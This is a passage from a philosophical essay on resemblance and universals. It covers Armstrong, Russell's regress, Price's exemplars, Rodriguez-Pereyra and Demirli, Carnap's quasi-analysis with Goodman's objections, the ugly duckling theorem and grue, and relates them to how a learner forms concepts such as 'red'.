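Armstrong holds that properties which resemble each other are never really simple, and that they resemble each other because they share parts. For example, anything with a mass of five kilograms has a part with a mass of four kilograms. That part is most of the object, which is why the two masses are so similar. The more two properties overlap in this way, the more alike they are, and if they overlap completely they are one property. He suggests that colours also have a hidden complexity, as sounds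 do in their wave structure, and that this is why people notice a likeness between colours without noticing its source. He admits that the programme faces formidable difficulties. If it fails, he is prepared to accept that some universals resemble each other and that nothing explains why.

The fallback would considerably weaken his case for universals. He prefers them to tropes partly because they let him explain resemblance as identity, but if red and orange simply resemble each other, some resemblance is basic. The hidden complexity also has to be in the colors as they appear to a mind, since that is what Hume was writing about. Complexity in light or in surfaces might explain why blue things are like green things, but the look of blue does not seem to contain a part that is also in the look of green.

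This matters more to a learner than the matching apples do, because the child who learned "red" relied on inexact resemblance. If Hume is right about colours as they appear, those resemblances don't consist in sharing anything identical.

### Russell's regress

The best-known argument that resemblance needs universals is in Russell's *The World of Universals* (1912), a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*. Armstrong credits John Stuart Mill with anticipating the argument and Husserl with an earlier and more penetrating version.

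1. A nominalist who wants to avoid the universal whiteness picks one white patch as a standard, and says that a thing is white if it has the right sort of resemblance to this patch.
2. There are many white things, so the resemblance holds between many pairs, such as the patch and a swan, or the patch and a snowball.
3. Whatever holds of many pairs seems to be a universal, so resemblance is a universal.
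4. The nominalist may answer that each pair has its own particular resemblance, and that none of these occurs twice.
5. But they are all resemblances. To explain this without a universal, the nominalist has to say that they resemble one another.
6. This introduces further resemblances, about which the same question arises, and so on without end. The nominalist can stop only by admitting that resemblance is a universal.

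Russell then says that anyone who has admitted one universal has no reason to invent "difficult and unplausible theories" to avoid admitting whiteness as another. He grants that nobody can strictly prove that there are universals of quality, but he believes that such a proof is possible for relations. In his view, Berkeley and Hume went wrong by considering only qualities.

The last step is weaker than the rest. A philosopher could admit resemblance as the only universal and use it to explain whiteness, redness and everything else. This would no longer be nominalism, but it would require far fewer universals than Russell believed in.

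H. H. Price replied to the regress by distinguishing orders of resemblance. The likeness between two white patches is of the first order, the likeness between two such likenesses is of the second order, and so on. At each higher order, a nominalist can say that the resemblances below are alike without naming anything they share. Church, in *An Analysis of Resemblance*, similarly argues that "resemblance" does not name a common nature. Such a nature would either be nothing more than the particular resemblances, and so not distinct from them, or be a resemblance of no determinate kind, which he thinks nobody can conceive of.

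Price's reply shows that a nominalist is never forced to stop and admit a universal, but not that the endless series is harmless. Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but nobody thinks this makes rain mysterious. Russell's series would be harmful if each resemblance needed the next one to explain it.

Armstrong, who was once convinced by Russell's argument, came to think that the series is as harmless as the one about truth. He argues that resemblance is an *internal* relation, meaning that the natures of the things related settle whether it holds. The number four is greater than the number two because of what four and two are. Moving one apple a mile away changes its distance from the other without altering either apple in itself, but the apples can't stop matching unless at least one of them changes.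 Armstrong concludes that once the two apples exist, with the natures they have, their resemblance is nothing extra, and he calls it "an ontological free lunch". If resemblances are not additional entities, there is no growing collection of them that needs a universal.

This reply depends on what the natures of the apples are. A nominalist can't say that they consist of properties the apples share, so Armstrong proposes on the nominalist's behalf that each apple has a *particularised nature*. This is everything the apple is like, taken as one undivided whole that belongs to that apple alone. It also explains how an apple could be red even if nothing else existed for it to resemble.

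But an undivided nature cannot distinguish the different ways in which a thing resembles others. A red traffic light resembles other red things and other round things, and its single nature has to account for both. It would be more natural to say that it resembles some things because of its colour and others because of its shape. Causes raise the same difficulty. An object pushes down a scale pan because of its mass, not its electric charge, but its undivided nature contains no separate mass or charge.

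Rodriguez-Pereyra prefers not to appeal to natures. He says that the two apples, simply by existing, make it true that they resemble each other. An obvious objection is that one of the apples might have been green. Both would then have existed without matching, so their existence alone doesn't seem to guarantee the match.

His answer relies on the American philosopher David Lewis's theory of possible worlds. Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and that each thing exists in only one of them. On this theory, "this apple might have been green" means that a *counterpart* of it, a similar apple in another world, is green. This apple exists only in this world, where it matches the other apple here. So the two apples match in every world where both exist.

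Demirli (2025) objects in *The Metaphysics of Sparse Properties and Deep Resemblance Nominalism* that philosophers usually mean something else when they say that the existence of some things guarantees a truth. If the apples' existence really guaranteed that they match, their counterparts in other worlds would have to match too, and some don't. Rodriguez-Pereyra can reply that, on Lewis's theory, a guarantee means that the truth holds wherever the things themselves exist. So his answer to Russell will persuade only people who are willing to accept Lewis's worlds.

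Russell's argument also creates a difficulty for those who believe in universals. They say that an apple *instantiates* redness, meaning that redness is one of its properties. Instantiation also holds between a ball and roundness, and between a swan and whiteness, so by Russell's reasoning it should itself be a universal. The apple and redness would then have to instantiate instantiation, which would start another endless series.

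Armstrong thinks the regress is a somewhat bigger problem for universals than for resemblance. The apple and redness could both exist without the apple instantiating redness, so something has to tie them together. Armstrong accepts this tie as a basic feature of the world and says that every later step in the regress follows logically and adds nothing new. He isn't completely confident in this answer, but he says that if it fails, similar answers for resemblance may fail too, and an objection to every theory doesn't favour any of them. Russell's regress therefore does not prove that things can resemble one another only by sharing universals.

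### Price's exemplars

The regress begins with "the right sort of resemblance" to a white patch, and a nominalist needs to say which sort that is. A snowball resembles a white patch, but so does a black patch of the same size and shape. Price dealt with this by using several standard objects, or *exemplars*, instead of one. For "red" he suggested a tomato, a brick and a British postbox. A thing is red if it resembles each of these at least as closely as they resemble one another.

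Armstrong explains the test with a blue brick. It closely resembles the red brick, perhaps more than any tomato does, but it doesn't resemble the tomato and the postbox enough. For a broader term such as "coloured", the exemplars have to be less alike. Price thought it an advantage that resemblance comes in degrees, because classes based on it can then have uncertain boundaries.

Broad states the test more strictly in his review of Price. A thing passes if it resembles every exemplar at least as strongly as the two least similar exemplars resemble each other. He adds that the exemplars must be fairly alike in certain respects and as unlike as possible in all others.

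Price needs that addition because the tomato, the brick and the postbox are all solid, opaque objects that a person can touch. A red sunset is none of these, so it may well resemble the exemplars less than they resemble one another, and it would then fail the test for "red". If one of the exemplars were a sunset, the group would have less in common apart from its colour, and the test would work better.

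Broad presents his version as a more careful statement of Price's view, but it also exposes a weakness in that view. Price wanted to explain being red through resemblance, but his exemplars have to be alike in colour and unlike in everything else, so anyone who chooses them must already be able to tell colour from shape and solidity. This is a problem for an account of what being red is, since tomatoes were red before anyone existed to choose exemplars. It may not be a problem for an account of learning, because the father who teaches "red" already knows which things are red, and his daughter can learn from his examples without knowing why he chose them.

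### Hearts and kidneys

Suppose that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. Having a heart is still a different property from having kidneys. But according to resemblance nominalism, a horse has a heart because it resembles all the creatures with hearts, and has kidneys because it resembles all the creatures with kidneys. These are the same creatures, so the two properties seem to be one. Philosophers call this the *co-extension problem*.

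Universals and tropes avoid the problem because the horse can have two universals, or two tropes, that always occur together. As Armstrong explains, someone who compares only whole horses finds a single degree of resemblance between any two of them and cannot tell how much of it is due to their hearts and how much to their kidneys.

Rodriguez-Pereyra solves the problem by appealing to merely possible creatures. According to MacBride, Rodriguez-Pereyra thinks resemblance nominalists can allow for such properties only if they believe in other possible worlds. Some world contains creatures with hearts but no kidneys, and another contains creatures with kidneys but no hearts. The horse has a heart because it resembles all possible creatures with hearts, and it has kidneys because it resembles all possible creatures with kidneys, which are a different group.

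This doesn't help with properties that go together in every possible world, such as having three sides and having three angles. Rodriguez-Pereyra says, as David Lewis did, that these are one property with two names. That is hard to believe, because sides and angles seem to be different features of a triangle.

The solution works if one grants him the possible creatures, but MacBride doubts that it achieves much. Price and earlier resemblance nominalists tried to explain properties using only actual things or experiences, so success would have been remarkable. Success is much less surprising when every possible thing is available, and MacBride asks whether the metaphysician squeezed the rabbit into the hat before pulling it out.

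### A tie between one thing and many

Demirli proposes a version of resemblance nominalism that does not rely on other possible worlds. In this version, resemblance holds between one thing and many things taken together, rather than between two things as in the usual account. Demirli also denies that resemblance is internal, and treats it as a basic tie, comparable to the one Armstrong places between an apple and redness.

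Demirli illustrates collective resemblance with a world that contains only five people: Meloni, Merkel, Macron, Donatello and Fabio. Meloni is a politician because she collectively resembles Meloni, Merkel and Macron. She is Italian because she collectively resembles Meloni, Donatello and Fabio. Nothing further explains either resemblance. Demirli argues that collective resemblance also avoids imperfect community and companionship, two technical difficulties for resemblance in pairs. Guigon had already argued in *The Metaphysics of Resemblance* that resemblance can hold among more than two things at once.

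The first problem is that likeness no longer depends on what things are like in themselves. Demirli compares particulars to the points in a network, which have no qualities apart from their connections, and says that if God had created all the particulars but forgotten to tie them together, none would have resembled any other. But the two apples seem to match because of how each one is, and it is hard to imagine them ceasing to match while staying exactly as they are.

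Russell's question also applies to Demirli's theory. Armstrong answered it by arguing that resemblance adds nothing to the things that resemble each other, but Demirli's ties do add something. Meloni and Macron each have a separate tie of resemblance to the politicians, which raises the question of what makes these ties the same kind. Demirli could reply, as Armstrong does about instantiation, that explanation has to stop somewhere, but then the new theory has no advantage over universals on this point.

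Another difficulty arises if the same animals have both hearts and kidneys, because a tie to all the animals with hearts is then also a tie to all the animals with kidneys. Demirli responds that there are two groups, because an animal considered as having a heart has its heart essentially and its kidneys only by accident, while the reverse is true of an animal considered as having kidneys. In this account, these are brute facts about what is possible for the animals. Demirli admits that this counts the same animal twice and departs from strict nominalism, but argues that appealing to merely possible animals is no better.

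That may be right as a comparison with Rodriguez-Pereyra. But a horse probably cannot have its heart essentially under one description and only accidentally under another unless something about the horse already distinguishes having a heart from having kidneys. If something does, it is close to being the property Demirli hoped to explain.

### Likeness and knowledge without universals

Armstrong, the trope theorists, Rodriguez-Pereyra and Demirli can all accept that "red" applies to both apples only if the apples are alike, so someone can reject universals and still accept premise 2.

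Quine's position is harder to classify. He doesn't deny that red apples look alike, and he could agree that "red" is never true of two things that are unlike in colour. But he thinks nothing explains why both apples are red, so he would not accept that the word applies to them *because* they resemble each other. A reader who follows him can accept premise 2 as a claim about red things, but not as an explanation of how general terms work. Showing that the premise is false would require a concept that applies to things that are not alike in any relevant way, and no argument against universals provides one.

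These theories do differ in how easily a learner could register a likeness. If the apples share a universal or have matching tropes, the child can see what makes them both red by looking at them. If being red consists in resembling every possible red thing, she sees only a tiny part of what makes them red. Rodriguez-Pereyra's full theory also requires that pairs of red things resemble one another, and pairs of those pairs, and so on. MacBride objects that this makes it mysterious how anyone could perceive that things have a colour in common.

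Rodriguez-Pereyra replies that people can see that something is gold without seeing that it has atomic number 79. MacBride grants this but thinks there must still be an intelligible connection between how a thing looks and what makes it so. Water's molecular composition gives rise to its watery appearance, but it is unclear whether an endless hierarchy of pairs similarly gives rise to the appearance of red. The objection seems right, but it applies to one theory of what makes things red. It doesn't apply to a nominalist with a simpler view, who says only that the child notices that the ball and the mitten are alike.

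Believers in universals also claim to explain better how people learn about unobserved cases. *The Superiority of Universals Over Resemblance Nominalism* (2020) includes the objection that resemblance nominalism cannot explain why inductive reasoning is reliable. Armstrong held that laws of nature are relations between universals. If one universal necessitates another, this explains why the two have always occurred together so far and supports the prediction that they will continue to. David Lewis and others replied that such a relation is itself mysterious, and that it is unclear how it could apply to unobserved cases.

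If Armstrong is right about laws, universals help to explain how the child can know that the next red tomato will be sweeter than a green one. But this explanation concerns the connection between redness and sweetness, which is separate from the likeness of red things to one another, as Kant's example of erratic cinnabar showed. A nominalist may find it harder to explain why tomatoes go on behaving as they have, but can still hold that they are alike enough for one concept to apply to them all.

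## Building concepts from remembered similarity

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to show in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928) that similarity between experiences, together with logic, is enough to define every concept that science needs. The *Aufbau*, as philosophers call the book, is the fullest attempt to build concepts in this way. Premise 4 in the argument about general knowledge makes similarity between qualia necessary for registering any likeness, whereas Carnap wanted similarity between experiences to be sufficient for concepts.

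### One relation between experiences

Carnap starts from *elementary experiences*, each of which is everything a person experiences at one moment, including sights, sounds, bodily feelings and emotions. If the child looks at the red ball while her father is talking and the kitchen smells of toast, all of this is part of one elementary experience. Earlier empiricists had started from smaller items, such as a patch of colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Aufbau*, Carnap took Gestalt psychology to show that whole experiences come first and separate sensations come later.

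The only relation Carnap assumes between these experiences is *recollection of similarity*. It holds between an earlier and a later experience when the person remembers the earlier one as partly similar to the later one. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, gives the example of someone who sees a light red spot in the upper left of her visual field and, a little later, a dark red spot in the middle left. The colours and positions are close, so the two experiences count as similar even if they differ in every other way.

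Carnap's system uses only similarities that the person remembers. The relation also doesn't specify how two experiences are similar. It is the same whether they are similar because of a red patch or because of the smell of toast. Carnap could not add this information, because colour and smell are among the concepts he wanted to define.

He offered his definitions as what he called a rational reconstruction, which replaces something people do largely by intuition with explicit logical steps. He did not claim that children work through the definitions, so it is no objection that nobody thinks this way. The system fails only if remembered similarities don't contain enough information to yield the right concepts.

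Carnap planned to define qualities first, then the separate senses, then physical objects, other people's minds and finally cultural phenomena such as religions. He allowed himself so few starting concepts that he could not define vision as the sense by which people see colours. Instead, he described it as the only sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, two for place in the visual field and one each for hue, saturation and brightness. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a mistake in this definition. Carnap assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences, and any finite collection has dimension zero under the standard mathematical definition of dimension he was using.

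The plan ran into more serious trouble with physical objects. Carnap proposed to assign colours to points in space and time in whatever way made the resulting world change as little as possible. Quine objected that this rule can help us decide when to say that a colour is at a certain point, but doesn't let us translate that statement into one about remembered similarities. Most philosophers accept this objection. But it leaves open whether Carnap could define qualities such as "red", which come much earlier in the construction.

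### Quasi-analysis

Some relations, like exact resemblance in shade, sort things into classes that never overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of being the same model of car, which lets someone treat the class of all Volkswagen Beetles as the type "Beetle".

Partial similarity is not transitive. A purple experience may be similar to both a red one and a blue one, although the red and the blue are not similar to each other. Carnap therefore needed a method that lets classes overlap. He called it *quasi-analysis* because its result looks like a division of experiences into parts, although his system treats experiences as having no parts. In its simplest form, it has three steps.

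1. List every pair of similar experiences.
2. Find each class whose members are all similar to one another and to which nothing more can be added without spoiling this. Carnap calls such a class a *similarity circle*.
3. Treat each similarity circle as a quality, which an experience has if it belongs to the circle.

Suppose that a listener hears the note C, the chord C–G, the note G, the chord G–D and the note D. She can't pick out notes within a chord, and hears each of the five sounds as an undivided whole. But she remembers which sounds were alike, and in fact two sounds strike her as alike whenever they have a note in common. Her list has five pairs:

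- C and C–G
- C–G and G
- C–G and G–D
- G and G–D
- G–D and D

There are three similarity circles. The first contains C and C–G, the second contains C–G, G and G–D, and the third contains G–D and D. These circles group exactly the sounds that contain C, G and D, respectively. The chord C–G belongs to the circles for both C and G, so the listener can describe it as having two qualities, although she began with only a list of which sounds were alike.

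Carnap's *Quasi-analysis* (2022), the English translation of a 1923 manuscript, works through a harder case with twelve sounds and thirty-two similar pairs. It also sets four requirements for the result. Similar sounds must share at least one quality, and sounds that are not similar must share none. Sounds that are similar to exactly the same things must have exactly the same qualities. Finally, removing any quality must break at least one of the other requirements.

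The twelve sounds contain six different notes: C, D, E, F, G and A. The method finds seven similarity circles, five of which correspond to C, D, F, G and A. The other two don't correspond to any note, and no circle corresponds to E. Goodman later named both kinds of error.

### Imperfect community

Goodman's simplest counterexample to Carnap's quasi-analysis appears in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972). In it, one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, so all three belong to one similarity circle. Quasi-analysis treats this circle as a quality, but no colour is on all three discs. Goodman calls such a group an *imperfect community*.

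If we replace them with three discs that are green all over, any two are again alike, so the list of similar pairs is the same as before. But all three now share a colour. No method that uses only the list can therefore give the right answer for both sets of discs.

Carnap knew that his method could go wrong, but said the problem would not matter for anyone whose experiences were numerous and varied enough. We can test this by adding a plain red disc, a plain blue disc and a plain yellow disc to Goodman's original three. There are now four similarity circles. One contains every disc with red on it, another every disc with blue and another every disc with yellow. The fourth is the imperfect community, which still contains the three two-coloured discs.

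The requirement that there be no unnecessary qualities removes the fourth circle. Any two of the two-coloured discs already share red, blue or yellow, so the extra quality isn't needed to explain why they are alike. Carnap removes the two false circles in his musical example in the same way. Del Sordo and Mormann (2022) point out in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general* that the *Aufbau* mentions only two of the manuscript's four requirements, so readers of the book alone saw a cruder method than the one Carnap had worked out.

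But the requirement can also remove a real quality. Suppose that each two-coloured disc has a small green dot and the plain discs have none. Any two of the two-coloured discs were already alike, so the dots add no new pairs to the list. The method therefore gives the same result as before and discards the class of discs with green on them.

Carnap also said that where quasi-analysis fails, a real person's thinking would go wrong too. This is hard to believe in the case of the discs. A child looking at the three two-coloured discs can see that no colour appears on all of them, and she can see any green dots. She can do this because she notices in what way two discs are alike, and Carnap's list leaves this out.

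Leitgeb argues that such cases are not rare in a normal life. He thinks an ordinary person's experiences would be extremely likely to produce qualities that differ significantly from the intended ones, and that the problem remains even when her experiences are as varied as possible.

### Companionship

In the other kind of error, the method misses a quality. Suppose that every disc with blue also has green, but some discs have green without blue. All the discs with green are alike, so they form one similarity circle. The discs with blue are also alike, but they don't form a separate circle, because every other green disc is similar to all of them and could be added. So the method finds green but misses blue. Blue is then a *companion* of green, and Goodman calls this the companionship difficulty.

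In Carnap's example, the note E occurs only in sounds that also contain C, so the note C on its own is similar to every sound that contains E. Quasi-analysis therefore gives the chord C–E and the single note C exactly the same qualities. This did not worry Carnap, because he wanted quasi-analysis to add nothing to the list of similar pairs, and in that list the two sounds are similar to exactly the same things. But anyone with normal hearing can tell a single note from a chord.

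More experience can solve the companionship problem. If the listener hears E alone even once, that sound is similar to the chords that contain E but not to the note C, so the sounds with E form a circle of their own. Similarly, one blue disc without any green would give blue its own circle again. The co-extension problem about hearts and kidneys is harder, since no further observation of actual animals could separate having a heart from having kidneys.

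Carnap faced another difficulty in the *Aufbau* because he wanted to define precise shades as well as broad qualities. He counted experiences as similar when their colours are close, even if not identical, so a similarity circle corresponds to a range, such as various reds in one part of the visual field. He looked for precise shades where these ranges overlap. But one experience can contain both a red patch and the smell of toast, so a circle for reds can overlap with a circle for smells, and this overlap does not correspond to any shade. Carnap proposed to ignore any overlap that is small compared with the circles. That would not work for a child who usually sees her red mitten in a kitchen that smells of toast, because for her the overlap is large.

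### Comparing pairs

Quasi-analysis fails on the discs because two of them are alike in one way and another two in a different way. Rodriguez-Pereyra solves this by comparing pairs of things as well as single things. His theory is meant to explain what gives things their properties, not to rescue Carnap's account of experience, but the method applies to the same problem.

Let f(x) be the set of colours on a disc x. For a pair of discs, let f be the set of colours that both of them have. Two discs, or two pairs, resemble each other in the required sense if their sets have at least one member in common:

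f(x) ∩ f(y) ≠ ∅

The set for the red-blue disc and the blue-yellow disc is {blue}, and the set for the blue-yellow disc and the yellow-red disc is {yellow}. These sets share no member, so the two pairs don't resemble each other, and the three discs don't count as sharing a quality. With the three green discs, the set for every pair is {green}, so all the pairs resemble one another.

Comparing pairs is not always enough. Five discs could each have four of the same five colours, with each disc lacking a different one. Any four discs would then have a colour in common, but no colour would be on all five. Two pairs contain at most four discs, so every pair would resemble every other pair, and the test would give the wrong result that all five discs share a quality. Comparing pairs of pairs reveals the error, because two of them can include all five discs. Larger groups may need comparisons between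 pairs of pairs of pairs, so Rodriguez-Pereyra requires resemblance at every level, with no highest level.

Bottani, in *Two Problems for Resemblance Nominalism*, objects that this solution is circular. Resemblance was supposed to explain what it is to share a property, but under the formula, pairs resemble each other when all their members share a property. Bottani suspects that the theory amounts to the platitude that things share a property if and only if they do. Rodriguez-Pereyra answers that the formula only helps us identify the right kind of resemblance, and that things share properties because they resemble each other in this way. MacBride thinks the two sides are at an impasse that they could end only by agreeing on how to tell when a theory is really committed to properties.

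The circularity matters less for a learner, who needs to be able to notice when two likenesses are of the same kind. People evidently have this ability. The child can see that the ball is like the mitten in the same way the mitten is like the tomato, and in a different way from how the ball is like an orange. But this ability amounts to noticing respects of similarity, so adding it to Carnap's system gives the learner something Carnap hoped to construct.

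### Comparing many things at once

Another repair is to replace similarity between two things with a relation among many. A relation among three things would solve the problem with Goodman's discs, since it would hold among the three green discs but not among the two-coloured ones. But even a relation among four things would fail for the five discs. Every four of them share a colour, as do every four of five plain green discs, so a list of all the groups of four that are alike would not distinguish the two cases. For any fixed number, a slightly larger group causes the same problem. Leitgeb concludes more generally that no similarity relation among a fixed number of experiences contains enough information to recover the qualities in every case.

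David Lewis avoided this limit in 1983 by allowing the relation to hold among any number of things, even infinitely many. Demirli's collective resemblance also holds among any number of things. Lewis also made the relation one of contrast, in which some things resemble one another and do not resemble certain others in the same way. The contrast solves the companionship difficulty. The discs with blue resemble one another in a way that they don't resemble the discs with green but no blue, so blue is no longer lost.

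Leitgeb says that a method based on a relation of this sort always gives the right qualities. This is not very surprising, because the relation is so strong. A child who could register that the ball, the mitten and the tomato are alike in a way that a green tomato is not would already have formed most of the concept "red". The repair accurately describes what she has achieved, but it doesn't explain how she could build the concept from simpler memories of one experience being like another.

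### Two later reconstructions

The Carnap scholar Thomas Mormann thinks Goodman's verdict was too harsh. His paper *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis* (1994) treats quasi-analysis as a way of representing a pattern of similarities, much as numbers represent lengths. Several representations may fit one pattern equally well, just as several scientific theories may fit the same data. On this account, the method is not at fault for failing to find the one true set of qualities. In his manuscript, Carnap had already allowed for more than one result. He recommended choosing the result with the fewest qualities and thought that the choice between tied results made no difference.

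This is a good defence of quasi-analysis as mathematics. But even on this defence, the similar pairs do not determine the qualities, so a learner who has to choose between several sets of qualities needs more than the pairs to guide her.

Leitgeb instead gives the system a richer starting point by replacing whole experiences with tropes of experience, such as the particular range of red that has filled the upper left of someone's visual field for the last few moments. He relates tropes by their order in time and by whether they overlap in quality, and defines similarity later. He argues that such a system can avoid Goodman's objections and capture what scientific statements imply about experience, though not their whole meaning. But his learner starts with experiences already divided into parts, such as a patch of red or a sound, whereas Carnap had hoped to explain how anyone could arrive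 at that division.

### Goodman's qualia

Goodman also started from qualities. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), he takes the colours, places and times that occur in experience as basic and calls them qualia. Like C. I. Lewis's qualia, they can recur and so count as universals. Goodman still called himself a nominalist, by which he meant that he did not believe in classes.

Goodman starts with colours, so imperfect communities no longer prevent him from finding them. His main task is to construct particulars from qualities, whereas Carnap had to construct qualities from particular experiences. Goodman does this by assuming a relation of togetherness. When a colour, a place in the visual field and a time occur together, they make up a particular spot of colour at a moment.

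Nothing in a collection of separate colours makes orange closer to red than to green. Goodman orders the colours by a relation he calls *matching*. Two colours match if someone who compares them directly notices no difference. Colours that match can still be different colours, because matching is not transitive. As with the paint samples running from red to yellow, small differences can add up, so that one colour matches a second and the second matches a third, but the first doesn't match the third.

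Suppose five shades in a row are numbered from 1 to 5, and each matches only itself and its immediate neighbours. Shade 2 then matches shade 3, and shade 3 matches shade 4, but shade 2 does not match shade 4. If matching shades were always identical, shades 2, 3 and 4 would all be the same shade, and shade 2 would have to match shade 4. Since it does not, matching shades are not always identical.

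Goodman therefore defines two qualia as identical if and only if they match all the same qualia. Shades 2 and 3 match, but they are different qualia because shade 1 matches shade 2 and not shade 3. Matching also gives the order of the row. Shade 2 lies between shades 1 and 3 because it matches both, while they don't match each other.

By Goodman's definition, two colours can be different qualia even when nobody can see a difference between them. This may seem odd, because a quale is supposed to be how something looks. Goodman can reply that the difference does show in how they look, but only when someone compares each of them with a third colour. This is reasonable, but it has the strange consequence that whether two colours are identical can depend on which other colours there are. If there were only shades 1 and 2, each would match everything that the other matched, so the definition would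 make them a single shade.

Carnap's manuscript contains the same idea, since he required sounds that are similar to exactly the same things to have exactly the same qualities. Mormann, in *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*, also treats such items as one, because nothing in the pattern of similarities distinguishes them. He complains that most of Carnap's readers, including Goodman and Quine, overlooked this part of the theory. The rule is clearly mistaken when applied to whole experiences, because it merges a note with a chord. It is more plausible for single shades, which have fewer features that it could leave out.

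Goodman's system does not explain how a child acquires the concept "red" either. Matching puts the shades in order, but like resemblance to the ball, it doesn't determine where "red" stops. It also doesn't help her recognise a shade she saw a day earlier.

### Whether similarity is enough

Knowing which pairs of experiences are similar is not enough to form concepts. The two-coloured discs and the green discs produce the same list of similar pairs but require different concepts, so someone who had only the list could not tell which concepts to form, even with unlimited memory and perfect logic. A learner also needs some sensitivity to how things are alike. She might notice that two likenesses are of the same kind, or see that a whole group is alike in contrast to other things, or have experiences that already come divided into colours, sounds and smells.

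None of this counts against premise 4, because similarity between experiences could be necessary for concepts without being sufficient, as flour is for bread. The repairs give the premise only weak support. They all keep some form of likeness, whether between pairs, among groups, between overlapping tropes or between matching colours, but that is to be expected, since Carnap and his successors set out to build concepts from likeness.

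Carnap thought that a system of concepts could begin with experiences, subatomic particles, or points in space and time, and that either physical starting point would be better for stating the laws of nature. He chose experiences in the *Aufbau* because he wanted his definitions to follow the order in which people come to know things, with their own experiences first. That order is an assumption about knowledge that the definitions do not prove.

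Carnap defines an elementary experience as anything that stands in the relation of remembered similarity to something. If no experience ever reminded a person of another, she would have no elementary experiences by this definition, and Carnap's system would have nothing to build from. Yet she might still see colours and hear sounds. Her exclusion follows from how Carnap built his system, and it would take a separate argument to show that she could form no concepts.

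## Objective similarity and the similarity a learner needs

Carnap's system starts from a list of pairs of experiences that a person remembers as similar, and it would be useless if the list included every pair. Goodman used two-coloured discs to show that such a list cannot determine the right qualities. He also doubted that anyone could draw up the list without further guidance. Every pair of things would count as similar if sharing one property were enough, and no pair would if they had to share all their properties.

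In the last of his *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman argues that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties either, because the count comes out the same for every pair of things. If he is right, we can't explain why a red ball is more like a red mitten than like a lump of coal by saying that the ball and the mitten have more properties in common.

### Counting shared properties

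In Goodman's calculation, belonging to a class counts as a property, and any collection of things counts as a class. Suppose the ball, the mitten and the coal are the only things that exist. They form seven classes: three with one member, three with two members, and one with all three. The ball and the mitten share two of these classes, the one containing just those two and the one containing everything. But the ball and the coal also share two, for the same reason.

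Adding a tomato makes fifteen classes. The ball and the mitten now belong together in four of them: on their own, with the coal, with the tomato, and with both. The ball and the coal also belong together in four: on their own, with the mitten, with the tomato, and with both.

The pattern holds for any number of things, n. A class that contains both the ball and the mitten may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes. The count is the same for any two things.

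| Number of things | All properties | Shared by any two | Had by only the first | Had by only the second | Had by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| n | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2ⁿ⁻² | 2ⁿ⁻² | 2ⁿ⁻² | 2ⁿ⁻² − 1 |

Many people will object that belonging to the class of the ball and the coal is not a property in any ordinary sense. Goodman considered talk of properties slang for talk of predicates, expressions such as "is red" that are true or false of things. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result about predicates. He named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as much alike as two different swans.

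Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* The proof assumes that we can combine predicates freely with "and", "or" and "not", and that predicates true of the same possible things count as a single predicate.

Suppose the only basic predicates are "red" and "round". Then there are four complete descriptions of a thing: red and round, red but not round, round but not red, and neither. Each predicate allows a different set of these descriptions, so there are 2⁴, or sixteen, predicates, including one that allows all four descriptions and one that allows none. The ball is red and round, the mitten is red but not round, and a blue boot is neither.

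The ball and the mitten share four predicates:

- "red"
- "red or round"
- "red or not round"
- "red or not red"

The ball and the boot also share four:

- "both red and round, or neither"
- "red or not round"
- "round or not red"
- "red or not red"

The same happens however many basic predicates there are. Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of predicates two things share by the number that at least one of them satisfies. This ratio is 4/12 for each pair in the example, and it is 1/3 for any two things that differ, if the number of predicates is finite.

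Logic alone doesn't determine which predicates are simple and which are contrived, because that depends on which words a language treats as basic. In our language, "red" is simple and "both red and round, or neither" is contrived. But another language could have a single word, "matched", for the second predicate. If its basic words were "red" and "matched", its speakers would have to define a round thing as one that is both red and matched, or neither, and "round" would be the contrived predicate.

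Philosophers often put the point in terms of infinity. David Lewis wrote that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly dissimilar. Blumson warns that this makes the problem seem to depend on infinity, when the result already holds for a few predicates.

A raven is surely more like a magpie than like a writing desk, so it is more reasonable to conclude that resemblance does not depend on the number of shared predicates alone than that all things are equally alike. Some writers come close to the second conclusion. Blumson quotes the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who say that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar, and conclude that biologists cannot classify organisms by overall similarity.

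### Grue

Because "resemble" is ambiguous, these results create a dilemma for premise 2. If sharing any predicate is enough for resemblance, the ball resembles both the coal and the fire engine, and the premise is trivial. If resemblance requires more, the premise is false of terms such as "gift". Goodman invented another such term, "grue", which also raises a problem about prediction.

The word "grue" is defined relative to some future moment, such as midnight tonight. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before midnight, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before midnight. An emerald that a jeweller examined yesterday is grue, because it is green. A sapphire that will stay buried until next year is also grue, because it is blue. Neither stone has to change colour at midnight to be grue. The two stones differ in colour, yet "grue" is true of both, and anyone who understands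 the definition can apply it.

The problem about prediction arises because every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People infer from this evidence that emeralds first examined tomorrow will be green. By the same reasoning, they could infer that those emeralds will be grue, and therefore blue. With similar definitions, someone could use the same evidence to predict that they will be red, or soft.

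Goodman called predicates such as "green" *projectible*, meaning that their observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Grue" is true of the same observed emeralds as "green" but is not projectible, and it is hard to say what makes the difference.

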